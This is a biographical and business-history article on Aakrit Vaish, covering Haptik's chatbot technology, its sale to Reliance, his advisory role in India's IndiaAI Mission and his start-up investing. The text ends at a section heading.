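# Aakrit Vaish: from founding Haptik to the IndiaAI Mission and venture investing

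## Education, early jobs and the building of Haptik, to 2018

Aakrit Vaish is an Indian entrepreneur and investor who co-founded the chatbot company Haptik in 2013, later advised the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, and now runs Activate, a venture fund for AI start-ups. Haptik makes conversational AI, software that answers people or carries out tasks for them through typed or spoken dialogue. Reliance's purchase of Haptik in 2019 was India's largest AI acquisition up to then, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Aakrit Vaish*.

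### From Illinois to Mumbai

Vaish earned a degree in industrial engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign between 2004 and 2008. Haptik's other founder, Swapan Rajdev, was a roommate there, according to *Five years later*, an article for the university (Fishman, 2018). In *Q&A with Aakrit Vaish* (Sims, 2025), Vaish credited Illinois with the wish to start companies at all. By the third year, Vaish had learned how many technology founders had studied there, including some of those behind PayPal and YouTube, and was going to the computer science department's entrepreneurship meetings.

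Vaish worked at Deloitte Consulting before he joined Flurry, a San Francisco company whose tools measured how people used mobile apps. Stackforce's *Aakrit Vaish*, a copy of his professional profile, lists him at Deloitte from July 2008 to May 2010, doing IT work for public-sector clients in the San Francisco Bay Area, and then at Flurry as "Employee #20". Two short biographies, 100X.VC's *Aakrit Vaish* and Jio Institute's *Aakrit Vaish*, leave out Deloitte and start his career at Flurry as its "12th employee". Their wording is almost identical, so they probably copy one text and should count as one account. Soni's 2016 magazine profile, *Behind the Scenes of Haptik, Chat Based Personal Assistance*, also places Vaish at Deloitte from 2008 to 2010, performing well but bored, which confirms that this job came first. His employee number at Flurry remains uncertain because both figures probably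 come from Vaish himself.

In September 2011 Vaish moved to Mumbai to set up Flurry's India office, which he ran until June 2013. Yahoo bought Flurry a year later. Vaish next co-founded Flat.to, a housing site for students and bachelors, and was, according to the profile, its sole investor. Haptik started at almost the same time. Soni writes that Vaish worked on it from home in August 2013 and moved into the Flat.to team's office within a month. CommonFloor, a larger property site, bought Flat.to in April 2014.

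### The idea, and an app run by people

Flurry's customers included WhatsApp, WeChat and other messaging services, and Vaish could see their usage data. In an interview with Sar, in *A decade's pursuit in a category filled with failed promises*, Vaish recalled that people used messaging apps more heavily than any other kind, including games and social networks. This raised the question of why messaging a business could not be as easy as messaging a friend. Soni gives a different origin, in which a delegate at a 2011 conference asked Vaish for an app that could message an airline to book a ticket. The two stories fit together well enough, with the data drawing Vaish to messaging and the delegate suggesting a use for it.

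Haptik's app went live on the night of 31 March 2014. The chat staff finished at 10 pm, but nobody had closed the service, so the founders and their developers answered messages until 8 am. Rajdev then released an update that closed the service at night.

At this stage Haptik was a customer-support chat service in which a person answered each user's question within about four minutes. Business Standard's *Haptik raises USD 1 million from Kalaara Capital* (2014) described an in-house team of experts covering 12 sectors, such as telecoms and banking. In Franchise India's *Haptik A revolution in the digital space*, Vaish said that companies could also answer their own customers through Haptik for a pay-as-you-go fee, and that Haptik was targeting about $1 million in revenue in the 2015 financial year. In Inc42's *Haptik Raises $ 1Mn From Kalaari Capital*, Rajesh Raju of Kalaari Capital, the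 venture firm investing in Haptik, predicted that the service could grow into a full personal assistant.

Haptik's assistant needed a lot of staff. By May 2015 the company had 125 experts answering chats and expected to have 180 by the end of June, according to Firstpost's *Haptik app, a mobile personal assistant that brings information at your fingertips*. The app then had a little over 50,000 monthly users, or roughly 400 per expert.

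Haptik first used software to help these employees. Its *Building Augmented Intelligence*, an early engineering post, describes a program that sorted each incoming message by type (a greeting, a query, a clarification or a closing courtesy). The program searched a store of earlier knowledge for answers to queries and showed the best one to the expert, who still dealt with the user. By July 2016, a bot took the initial inquiry and people did the choosing and recommending, as Vaish explained in VentureBeat's *Haptik built an A.I. personal assistant in India. Here's what they learned*. Users had "very low tolerance for when a bot breaks", lower than for a faulty app. Indian users also liked forms and a predictable sequence of steps, and tended to see a free-form bot as underpowered. Haptik had found no mature AI platform in India to build on, so it wrote its own tools.

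### How software reads a cab request

One of those tools, Chatbot NER, is public. It performs named entity recognition, which means picking out the useful details in a sentence, such as a place, date or time, so that software can act on them. When a user types "Book a cab from Bandra tomorrow at 6:00 pm", for example, a cab company's computer needs the pick-up point (Bandra, a Mumbai suburb), the date and the time in separate fields. Haptik announced the release of Chatbot NER as open-source code at a Berlin conference on 26 June 2017, according to *Haptik has open sourced the AI technology behind its chatbots* (Vijeta, 2017).

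The bot first has to work out which task the user wants. In *Production Ready Chatbots*, Haptik's engineers Tammewar, Pamecha and colleagues (2017) explained how they did this for reminders, and a cab service could work the same way. They drew the conversation as a graph in which each point stood for one situation, such as "wake up reminder", and carried sample phrases, prepared replies and an action. The program turned the user's message and the sample phrases into lists of numbers that gave more weight to distinctive words, then scored how closely they matched. It chose the best match if the score passed a set threshold.

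Next come the details. Haptik's *Open Sourcing Chatbot* divides them into four types, each with its own method of detection:

- Numeral: quantities, sizes and budgets.
- Pattern: strings with a fixed shape, such as phone numbers, email addresses and ticket codes.
- Temporal: dates and times.
- Textual: names that the program looks up in a dictionary, such as cities, restaurants and dishes.

In the cab request, "Bandra" is a textual detail, while "tomorrow" and "6:00 pm" are temporal. The 2017 release used hand-written rules and word lists, with no trained model. Such rules need little data and an engineer can trace their mistakes, but the system misses any place that isn't on its list. The lists also determine how it labels ambiguous names, so in Haptik's sample sentence, a reminder to call "Mainland China", it labels the name as a restaurant.

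A cab company can't use the word "tomorrow" until it is converted to a calendar date. Haptik's *Open Source Entity Recognition for Indian Languages (NER)*, a post on the second version about three years later, gives an example of this conversion. The input is a Hindi sentence in Latin letters, "agla mangalvar ko mera birthday hai" (my birthday is next Tuesday). The output keeps the original words for Tuesday and adds the day 12, the month 10 and the year 2018. (12 October 2018 was a Friday, so the numbers are probably placeholders.) By then the system covered English and five Indian languages, including messages that mix them, according to the documentation in Haptik's *chatbot-ner*.

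The program then checks for empty fields. If the user had left out the time, the program would look up the prepared question for that field in a table, and the bot would send it. Once every field has a value, the program sends the order to the partner's system. Haptik made its first such connection for cabs in late 2015, with the ride-hailing company Ola, and people still did part of the work. The user tapped the cab task in the travel channel, and a Haptik assistant confirmed the location, found the nearest car and booked it, using what Gadgets 360's *Haptik Partners Ola to Enable Cab Bookings on Chat* described as a combination of AI and human inputs.

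In December 2016 Vaish told HuffPost (*Haptik personal assistant app introduces wallet*) that the new version aimed to have AI answer 85 percent of queries. The bot handled alarms and reminders, while people answered questions such as where to get a dog treated. Tammewar and colleagues measured actual performance by counting the reminder chats that software finished without human help over five days of real use. The graph system alone completed 69 percent. Most of its failures came from spelling mistakes, Hindi mixed into English and users who strayed from the expected path. The engineers therefore added a neural network, trained on about 612,000 past conversations, that composed a reply whenever the graph had none, and the share rose to 77 percent. If the network also failed, a human agent took over the chat.

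These are good figures for 2017, but they are for the easiest service in the app. The graph system sent at least one automatic reply in 88 percent of chats but completed only 69 percent, so a count of "queries answered" can look much better than a count of finished jobs. The neural network also made mistakes, such as answering a greeting for one Hindu festival, Mahashivratri, with good wishes for another, Diwali.

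### Money, and the move to corporate customers

Kalaari Capital invested the first $1 million in Haptik in September 2014. In 2015, after months of talks, a venture investor agreed to invest and then withdrew when Haptik had two months of cash left, Vaish told BloombergQuint's *The AI Assistant That Can Help Mukesh Ambani Take On Siri*. Times Internet, the digital arm of the group that publishes the *Times of India*, then provided the money. Babu, writing in Business Standard in September 2015, had listed Miten Sampat of Times Internet among Haptik's individual backers. The companies did not disclose the sum when they announced the round in April 2016. Global Venturing's *Times Internet provides $11m of assistance to Haptik* gave it as $11.2 million, citing TechCrunch, and Fishman later printed the same figure. Vaish described Times Internet to Fishman as a "majority strategic investor",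 so the founders had given up control well before the Reliance deal.

The consumer app grew after that, but it is hard to tell by how much from Haptik's own figures. The company claimed 500,000 unique users in late 2015 and 2 million active users in December 2016. Six months later, Vaish told Tech in Asia that the app had half a million active users (*India's chatbots pivot for survival in the age of Siri and Alexa*, 2017). Either the app lost three quarters of its users in half a year or the company was counting different things.

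Fishman dates the change of direction to 2016 and BloombergQuint to 2017. It seems to have been gradual rather than a single decision. In March 2017 the insurer HDFC Life launched a chatbot that ran on Haptik's technology, and Coca-Cola India licensed the technology for customer support the same year. Yet in June 2017 Vaish still described three sources of income to Tech in Asia: a small fee from merchants on each transaction, chatbots for big brands, and paid subscriptions for consumers. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Aakrit Vaish, CEO and Co-Founder of Haptik* (2019), Vaish said that companies whose staff had used the app were asking to license the technology under their own names, and that one salesperson signed 43 large clients. Haptik kept the app open to collect data and test features.

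By July 2018 Haptik had about 140 employees, and bots had replaced the experts in the app. In the year to March 2018 it lost Rs 22.5 crore on revenue of Rs 4.6 crore (about $0.7 million; a crore is ten million), according to company filings cited by BloombergQuint. Revenue was still below the $1 million that Vaish had hoped to reach in the 2015 financial year.

### Was the product too early?

Vaish attributes the consumer app's failure to timing. He told Sims that Haptik had a personal-assistant chatbot in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, but the technology was not ready and the company struggled to get its message across. He argues more generally that timing decides which start-ups succeed and that "it's as bad being early as it is being late". He bases this partly on a talk whose speaker had studied more than 1,000 successful start-ups and ranked timing above team, money and idea. If the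 sample included only successes, as Vaish describes it, it could not show what separates them from failures.

The comparison with ChatGPT also makes the 2014 product sound more advanced than it was. Reports from that year describe experts typing answers, and none mentions AI. The argument does hold for the cost of those experts. Better language software would have cut the wage bill and some of the errors that drove users away, and nothing on the market in 2015 could do what a language model does now.

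But the assistants that failed in those years had problems unrelated to language technology. According to Tech in Asia, similar services that had closed in Southeast Asia, including YesBoss in Indonesia and HeyKuya in the Philippines, had tried to do everything at once, depended on traditional vendors who were slow to adopt technology, and made too little money. The Indian assistants narrowed their range of tasks, which helped them complete more requests but brought in little revenue, because Ola, Uber, Paytm and the ticketing site BookMyShow already had the customers. A founder of Wishup, a rival assistant, said that merchants will not pay commission to a service that sends them few orders. Reminders, the part of Haptik that software handled best, were also its most used feature, according to Rajdev in *Assisting People at Haptik Using Amazon Polly*, but a reminder to drink water involves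 no merchant who could pay a fee.

Vaish has given similar explanations on other occasions. In 2019 Vaish told AI Time Journal that chat had sometimes become "a hindrance", and that shoppers who used it bought at a rate not much higher than on an ordinary screen. Haptik had already removed shopping from the app in 2016. Some years after the 2019 interview, Vaish told Sar that people had no good way to discover chatbots, and that outside customer support hardly any use had proved chat far better than ordinary buttons and menus. By then Vaish had concluded that the world would never need a consumer app of this kind, a much stronger claim than that the app came too soon.

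Demand from companies is rough evidence that weak technology was not the main obstacle. If it had been, companies should have turned the technology down too, but in 2017 they were asking for it, although the revenue suggests that they paid little. Vaish told Sar that he regretted not committing to business customers sooner.

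## The sale to Reliance and the departure as chief executive, 2019 to 2025

On 3 April 2019 Reliance Industries (2019), India's largest private-sector company, announced that its subsidiary Reliance Jio Digital Services had agreed to take over Haptik's business. The deal was a business transfer, meaning that Haptik would sell its operating business rather than its owners selling their shares. Reliance put the transaction at about Rs 700 crore, "including investment for growth and expansion", and the payment for the business at Rs 230 crore. It would hold about 87 percent, counting all stock options, and Haptik's founders and employees the rest. Times Internet, the majority investor since 2016, would leave. Kalaari Capital had cashed out in an earlier funding round, according to Entrackr, an Indian start-up news site.

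### What Reliance paid

Reliance's Rs 700 crore deal for Haptik included Rs 230 crore for the business, or about $34 million at the exchange rate in Inc42's *Reliance Jio Acquires Haptik For INR 230 Cr*, which converted the total to $102.3 million. Reliance planned to invest the other Rs 470 crore, about $69 million, in Haptik after buying it, over five years by Entrackr's account. The sellers would receive none of that investment. Many accounts of Vaish's career call the deal a $100 million acquisition, which roughly triples the price.

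From the start, some reports confused the price with the total size of the deal. *Jio acquires majority stake in AI firm Haptik for Rs 700 crore*, a news agency report carried by India TV, gave the full sum as the price, and the podcast Voicebot (2021) introduced Vaish as the head of a company bought "for $100 million". Reports that put the price at just over Rs 200 crore describe the same deal but count only the payment for the business. Haptik's own announcement accurately gave about $100 million as the "total transaction size, including primary capital investment".

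The buyer later took the name Jio Haptik Technologies, and its accounts for 2019–20 confirm the lower figure. They show that the transfer took effect on 1 March 2019 and that the company paid the Rs 230 crore before the end of that month, so Reliance already owned the business when it announced the deal. The price was about 50 times Haptik's revenue in the year to March 2018, and the buyer recorded almost all of it as intellectual property.

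The same accounts show that Reliance held every issued share and that the remaining 13 percent, for the founders and employees, consisted of options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. In October 2019 the company granted 5.87 million options at Rs 10 a share, to vest over five years if the holders met performance and other conditions. If all of them became shares, they would make up 12.8 percent of a total that included the 40 million shares Reliance held at the time of the deal, which matches the announced split. The minority stake was therefore a reward for staying on. Nobody had exercised the options by March 2025, when Reliance's digital holding company, Jio Platforms, still owned all the issued shares.

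Reliance does not seem to have invested the full Rs 470 crore either. Jio Haptik's *Financial Statements 2024-25* (2025) and the earlier accounts show Rs 83 crore in new shares beyond the purchase price, and Rs 130 crore in debentures, a form of loan that Haptik can convert into shares. That makes Rs 213 crore in six years, or 45 percent of the plan, and the last of it arrived in May 2023. Reliance had called its total an estimate, and it may have spent money on Haptik's products through other group companies. Including the purchase price, the accounts show Rs 443 crore in funding, or about $65 million at the 2019 exchange rate.

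### How the deal came about

Vaish gave this account of the negotiation to Sims six years later. Haptik was trying to sell its chatbots to large companies and had secured a meeting at Reliance. Vaish expected a routine meeting with the digital or IT staff, but the chairman's office called the day before to discuss the agenda. Two of the group's most senior executives came to the meeting with their own proposal. They asked about the founders' long-term plans, heard that they wanted to build a large and lasting business, and offered a much closer partnership than a supplier would have. The two sides shook hands on a deal within 48 hours.

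Vaish does not name the executives, and founders' stories tend to become simpler as they are retold. But the speed is believable because Reliance was buying start-ups quickly. Entrackr counted Haptik as Reliance's sixth acquisition in two months, after others including the technology firm Reverie (Rs 190 crore) and the delivery business Grab A Grub (Rs 106 crore). Reliance was probably looking for a company like Haptik before the meeting.

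Reliance said it was buying Haptik for Jio, its mobile network. Akash Ambani, a director of Jio, said in the announcement that voice would be the main way Indians used digital services and that Jio wanted devices that could hold a conversation in several languages. Haptik's team would go on running both the corporate business and "digital consumer assistants", so the deal briefly revived the consumer idea Haptik had been moving away from.

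### Haptik's products under Reliance

Corporate customers remained Haptik's main business. In September 2019 it bought Xcognition Technologies, a small company similar to itself, for less than Rs 1 crore. In 2020 it built the Indian government's coronavirus helpline on WhatsApp, a chatbot that answered questions from the public. The helpline suited the technology well because many people were asking a limited set of questions.

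The same year, Haptik launched Interakt, which lets small firms manage their customers and send marketing messages through WhatsApp. It came out of a special-projects team that explored problems related to those Haptik was already solving for its clients. Vaish told Sims that one of these problems turned out to matter to a very different group of customers. He spent a lot of time on the product early on before handing it to a team. By September 2025, more than 50,000 businesses were using it, according to Financial Express' *Jio Haptik Brings AI Agents to SMBs* (2025).

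About ten years after its founding, Haptik announced that its software had handled 15 billion messages to and from its clients' customers, and 10 billion one-way notifications. It had become a large supplier of text chat to companies, mostly in English. This was quite different from the plan in 2019, when Ambani had talked about voice in Indian languages. Only 23 percent of the two-way traffic was in a language other than English, although the platform supported more than 100 languages, partly through Microsoft's translation software. About 70 percent took place on websites and 17.7 percent on WhatsApp, and the breakdown had no category for voice.

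By then ChatGPT had changed what customers expected from a chatbot. Haptik rebuilt its products around large language models, the kind of AI that ChatGPT runs on, and sold the result as Contakt, a set of customer-service tools. "It feels like Day 1 all over again," Vaish said in the announcement. In February 2024 he advised founders not to adopt AI just because of the hype. This was consistent with Haptik's own decision, because a company that sells chatbots had little choice about using a much better way to produce replies, while most other start-ups could first ask which problem AI would solve for them. Vaish told Sims that Haptik itself was unclear for a long time about what customer problem it was solving.

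### Checking the growth figures

Vaish has given differing figures for Haptik's growth. Inc42's *Haptik’s Aakrit Vaish Steps Down, Ahshad Jussawalla Takes Over As CEO* quotes his post on X saying that Haptik had gone from a $500,000 business to $35 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) in five years, "while turning cash flow positive". In June 2025 Vaish told Sims that revenue had been under $1 million when Reliance invested and that Haptik was a "$40M+ business" five years later.

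The filed accounts allow a check. They cover the company from its first full year under Reliance:

| Year to March | Revenue (Rs crore) | Profit or loss before tax (Rs crore) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 8.14 | −31.70 |
| 2021 | 20.46 | −23.89 |
| 2022 | 36.95 | −11.58 |
| 2023 | 92.71 | 1.31 |
| 2024 | 156.14 | 16.62 |
| 2025 | 231.06 | 23.00 |

Haptik's revenue grew 28-fold in five years, so the claim of very fast growth is right. "Under $1 million" is a safer starting figure than $500,000, which may count only subscriptions. Haptik had revenue of about $0.7 million in the year to March 2018, and its first month under Reliance brought in Rs 0.53 crore, an annual rate of about $0.9 million.

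The end point is less certain. Revenue in the year to March 2025 was about $27 million. A figure of $35 million in early 2025 is plausible as an annual rate, because sales had grown 48 percent in a year and the latest months would have been well above the average. The $40 million figure is harder to support, because annual revenue was about $19 million five years after the deal and no year up to March 2025 came close to $40 million. Sales may have reached that annual rate by the June interview if they had kept growing as fast.

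Jio Haptik also spends much of its revenue on "messaging services", presumably the fees for delivering its clients' messages over WhatsApp and phone networks. In the year to March 2025 it spent Rs 145.55 crore on these, or 63 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent a year earlier. The remaining revenue, about Rs 85.5 crore (some $10 million), was only 5 percent higher than the year before, so nearly all of the year's growth came from sending more messages or paying more for them. If the $35 million of "recurring revenue" includes message fees, the term is generous, since a client can send fewer messages next month without cancelling.

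Reliance companies accounted for Rs 30.2 crore of Haptik's revenue in the latest year, or 13 percent, so orders from its owner were not the main source of its growth. Reliance Retail and Jio Platforms were the largest buyers in the group. Reliance's name may still have helped Haptik win outside customers. Vaish told Sims that Reliance's capital, credibility and support were decisive and that Haptik would not be where it is without Jio.

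Haptik's reported profit depends heavily on how it accounts for the cost of its software. Its early losses made the business look weaker than it was, because it spread the Rs 230 crore purchase price over ten years and charged about Rs 23 crore a year against profit. Jio Haptik's 2020–21 loss came almost entirely from this charge and a little ordinary depreciation. Recent profits overstate the strength of the business because Haptik records much of its spending on new products as an asset instead of an expense, and starts charging it against profit only when it judges a product ready. By March 2025 this asset had reached Rs 438 crore, of which Rs 158 crore was more than three years old. Charging it over ten years, the company's rule for finished software, would reduce profit by about Rs 44 crore a year, nearly twice the latest pre-tax profit.

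The "cash flow positive" claim needs the same qualification. Operations have generated cash since the year to March 2022, as Jio Haptik's accounts for 2021–22 show. But in every year up to March 2025, the company spent more on product development and equipment than operations brought in. The gap was Rs 41 crore in the year to March 2024 and Rs 0.3 crore the following year.

### The handover to Ahshad Jussawalla

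In early 2025, Vaish announced on X that he had handed the chief executive's job to Ahshad Jussawalla "last year" but would stay on the board. Inc42's undated article on the post refers to the arrival of OpenAI's Operator agent in India as recent news, so the post probably dates from late February or March 2025. Jussawalla had joined Haptik in 2021 after working at the ticketing site BookMyShow and two other companies, Mobikon and Wizly. Vaish said that Jussawalla was chosen after an extensive search.

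The copy of Vaish's professional profile gives December 2024 as the end of the job, and the accounts fit that date. Vaish signed Jio Haptik's *Financial Statements 2023-24* (2024) as a "whole time director" on 15 April 2024. He signed the next year's statements as "director" on 21 April 2025, and Jussawalla signed as chief executive. The company paid Vaish Rs 1.47 crore in the year to March 2025, down from Rs 2.07 crore the year before. That equals about eight and a half months' pay at the old rate, although a pay cut could have produced the same figure.

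In the post, Vaish credited Jussawalla with 30 percent growth "over this past year as incoming CEO", so Jussawalla was probably running much of the business during 2024, before Vaish formally left the job. This would explain how Vaish could begin advising the government around the same time.

Some later pages are out of date. Sims still called Vaish the co-founder and chief executive of Haptik in June 2025. The World Economic Forum has published two biographies of him, an older one that says he runs Jio Haptik and a later one that refers to Haptik in the past tense. The accounts signed in April 2025 are better evidence than any of these. Jussawalla signed them as chief executive, and Vaish was one of four directors who signed for the board.

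Under Jussawalla, Haptik moved from scripted chatbots to AI agents, software that can decide on and carry out several steps of a task. It also added agents that speak, six years after Ambani named voice as the reason for the purchase. Haptik's *2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) describes a cheaper version, sold through Interakt to clinics, schools and salons. It reports that early users automated up to 80 percent of their repetitive conversations, but gives no average. Interakt's customers sent more than 4 billion WhatsApp notifications during the year.

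## Advising the IndiaAI Mission, 2024 to 2025

Vaish became an adviser to the IndiaAI Mission in September 2024, a few months before stepping down as Haptik's chief executive, according to the copy of his profile on Stackforce. The cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years, and a division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it. The World Economic Forum's later biography of Vaish gives the budget as $1.5 billion, which is too high. The rupee budget was worth about $1.25 billion at the March 2024 exchange rate, and S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, gave the same figure in *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS.

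### The seven parts of the Mission

The government calls the Mission's seven parts "pillars". Its press office described them in PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), which also gives these figures:

- Compute: cheap access to GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do the arithmetic for most large AI models.
- Foundation models: support for Indian teams that build large AI models from broad data, which other developers can then adapt to many uses.
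- Datasets: a platform called AIKosh, with more than 3,000 datasets.
- Applications: money for software that addresses Indian problems in fields such as farming and health. The Mission had approved 30 projects by July 2025.
- Skills: support for 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and training labs in smaller cities.
- Start-up financing: so far, chiefly a programme that helps ten start-ups expand into Europe.
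- Safe and trusted AI: research on subjects such as reducing bias, and a safety institute.

Compute takes the largest share of the budget. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, puts it at over 40 percent (cited in Sahdev, 2026, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*).

### How the GPU scheme works

Private companies supply the chips, and the Mission pays up to 40 percent of eligible users' bills. In August 2024 MeitY asked companies to offer GPU time over the internet. Nineteen applied and ten passed the technical checks, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). For each type of chip, the lowest bid set the price, and the other bidders could join only by matching it.

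The lowest bid for one version of Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use to train large models, was Rs 170 an hour. MeitY listed the market price as Rs 480. A start-up with the full subsidy would therefore pay Rs 102, about a fifth of the market price. By October 2025 the government was advertising GPUs at Rs 65 an hour, less than a dollar.

Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply through a website. The Mission considers whether they are eligible, how many hours they want and how much subsidy they need, and it reviews large requests more closely (Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*).

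### How the Mission chose its model builders

On 30 January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that more than 18,000 GPUs were available, invited proposals for Indian foundation models and said that the Mission would set up a safety institute. The models had to be trained on Indian data. MeitY said it would judge each team's ability, technical plan, timetable, finances and legal compliance, and the likely uses of its model. Successful teams could receive grants and computing credits as they met agreed milestones, and the government could also invest in them in return for equity.

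The Mission received 67 proposals to build foundation models in the first phase and 120 in the second, according to Inc42's *Govt To ‘Pause’ Proposals For Building AI Foundational Models Post April 22*. By 30 April the total had reached 506, so most arrived in the last few weeks. The Mission chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, on 26 April. On 30 May it added Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI and brought its GPU total to 34,333, according to MeitY's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). It chose eight more teams in September.

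At first, the founders did not know how much help they would get. Soket had asked for GPU time and a grant of Rs 14.5 crore to prepare its data, but its chief executive told Inc42 in mid-2025 that the grant was uncertain. A year later, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that the Mission covers the teams' computing costs and adds 25 percent of that sum for expenses such as data and staff.

### What Vaish did, and when

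No government document setting out Vaish's appointment, duties, pay or dates appears to be public. The best independent evidence for the post is Outlook Business' *MeitY In Final Stages To Select LLMs For Govt Aid*, which reports a public conversation between Krishnan and "Aakrit Vaish, Adviser, IndiaAI Mission" at a national start-up fair in early April 2025. Krishnan, the head of the ministry, shared a stage with Vaish under that title, so there is little reason to doubt that the post existed, but it is much less clear what it involved.

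According to the World Economic Forum's biography, Vaish worked with MeitY "to help run the 7 pillars". His Stackforce profile describes "helping execute all pillars and programs" with a team. It also advertises jobs at the Mission in technology, data science and programme management, so recruitment may have been part of his work. Both descriptions probably come from Vaish. His later statements are more modest. In a December 2025 post on X, quoted by CIOL (2025), he said he had been able to "contribute to our sovereign AI strategy", meaning a plan for AI that India builds and controls itself. He told Sims that he had contributed to "national AI policy efforts". The available evidence supports the claim that he helped with the seven programmes, but not that he ran them.

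The dates conflict as well. Stackforce's copy of the profile lists the role as ending in March 2025, after about six months. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reported in February 2026 that Vaish had spent "a year as a full-time advisor". Inc42's mid-2025 feature *Inside India’s High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT* already called Vaish an "ex-advisor". The notes to Unstarted's April 2026 podcast *The man who sold his company to Jio for Rs. 700 Cr* still list the post as current.

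Vaish most likely advised the mission from September 2024 to about April 2025. The start-up fair took place just after the end date on the profile, so either he stayed slightly longer than the profile shows or the organisers used a title he no longer held. He could have served a full year only if he started earlier or finished later, and Inc42's wording makes a much later finish unlikely. The description "full-time" is also hard to reconcile with his job at Haptik, even if Jussawalla had taken over much of that job by then.

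According to the profile's dates, Vaish arrived a month after MeitY had asked companies to supply GPUs and was in the post for the January announcements. The choice of Sarvam and the increase to 34,333 GPUs came after March. Vaish may have helped prepare for either, but no source credits him with a particular decision. MeitY's January announcement names two ministers and three officials but not Vaish, though ministries seldom list their advisers.

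### The overlap with Reliance

Vaish held a senior position at a Reliance company throughout this period. If the profile is right, he was Haptik's chief executive for roughly the first four months of the government role and a board member for the rest. Even if the profile is wrong, his board seat overlapped with the government role, because he appeared as the Mission's adviser in early April 2025 and signed Haptik's accounts as a director on 21 April.

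Haptik's owner, Jio Platforms, was one of the ten companies that qualified to supply GPUs. It made the lowest hourly bid in six of the 30 categories, including some versions of Nvidia's H200 chip. MeitY opened the price bids on 22 January 2025, when, according to the profile, Vaish was an adviser. A technical committee had assessed the bidders, and no source links Vaish to its work or to any decision about Jio. Haptik was not among the 12 teams that the Mission chose to build models. The terms of Vaish's post are not public, so it is unclear whether he had to stay out of matters involving Reliance.

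### The warning about GPUs

After leaving the Mission, Vaish said in an Inc42 feature that India had long had plenty of GPUs but too few companies to use them, until demand for building language models suddenly jumped. He worried that the government might approve 12 or 13 companies and use up the existing capacity. He said new chips had to "come in on time" and expected six to ten more approvals by the end of 2025.

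The Mission had announced 34,333 GPUs, but 15,916 of them were not yet running. Dividing the remaining 18,417 equally among 12 teams would have given each about 1,500 and left none for the universities and smaller start-ups that the scheme also serves.

The eight approvals in September 2025 brought the total to 12, as forecast. The number of teams had tripled since May, but the pool of GPUs grew by only about a tenth, to 38,000 in October. The official figure was about the same the following June.

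Even so, there is no sign that the pool ran out, and several teams finished models. Sarvam, Gnani and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, launched theirs in February 2026, according to *From Proposals to Products*, a review by the Indian think tank IMPRI. Avataar, another of the 12, followed in June with Varya, which generates video. In November Chariot Artificial Intelligence released a language model and a speech model. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes Chariot as one of the first four teams chosen. None of MeitY's original four was called Chariot, so one of them has probably changed its name.

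But the total number of GPUs is a poor guide to what a team can use. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the chips are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. He also pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a state supercomputing facility for AI. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, complained that users could lease GPUs for only seven days at a time, which was a risk for anyone adapting a model, and that short contracts made costs hard to predict.

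Vaish was right to ask when the chips would be ready rather than rely on the headline number. But the complaints of 2026 are mostly about the terms and reliability of access, and they come from people who speak for researchers and ordinary start-ups. They do not show that the 12 chosen teams had too few chips, which is what he specifically feared.

Others disputed that GPUs were the main problem. Pranav Mistry, whose company TWO.AI had also applied to the Mission, told Inc42 that new methods had cut the computing needed for an advanced model to a tenth of what it was two years earlier. He wanted faster data systems and more direct control of the chips instead. TWO.AI already owned a GPU cluster, so it had less need of the government's. Sahdev argues that the price of computing falls without public help, and that the money should go to collecting data in India's languages, which no foreign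 company will do for India. This is a strong argument about a five-year budget, but a start-up that has to train its model this year cannot wait for prices to fall.

### Which models India should build

Vaish advised companies against competing with ChatGPT or Meta's Llama models because doing so would be very expensive. He favoured smaller "vertical" models, each built for a single industry or type of task. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, had gone further in 2024, saying India should leave the largest models to Silicon Valley and quickly build small ones. Opinion in the industry shifted in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost less than $6 million to train.

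The Mission backed both kinds of model. Sarvam and Soket planned to build general models with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Gnani's speech model was to have 14 billion, the same number as Varya has, according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026).

Vaish's point about cost holds up well. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the government's support for Sarvam at Rs 246.72 crore, or roughly $27 million. Inc42 cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that training a single leading model could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Sarvam could not match that spending, and its results suggest a narrower success. IMPRI compares Sarvam's models with open models of about the same size, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and reports that evaluations on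 Indian texts favoured Sarvam about 90 percent of the time. Those figures seem to come at least partly from Sarvam. If they are right, a fairly large general model can still be worth building for Indian languages, although Vaish's preference for small, specialised models would have ruled it out.

Vaish was optimistic overall about India's position in AI. In June 2025 he told Sims that the country was "barely 1.5 to 2 years behind the global frontier", compared with 5 to 15 years in earlier waves of technology. He did not say how he measured the gap, so the estimate is hard to check.

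Vaish appears to have said very little in public about AI safety, regulation or catastrophic risk.

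## Investing in start-ups and the Activate fund, to 2026

Vaish invested in other start-ups long before he left Haptik. By February 2026 he had backed more than 100, according to NDTV, including the online-education company Unacademy and the café chain Third Wave Coffee. He told Sims that friends often asked to invest alongside him, and that these requests led to Peercheque, an investment syndicate. He runs it with Miten Sampat, who had backed Haptik.

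### How Peercheque invests

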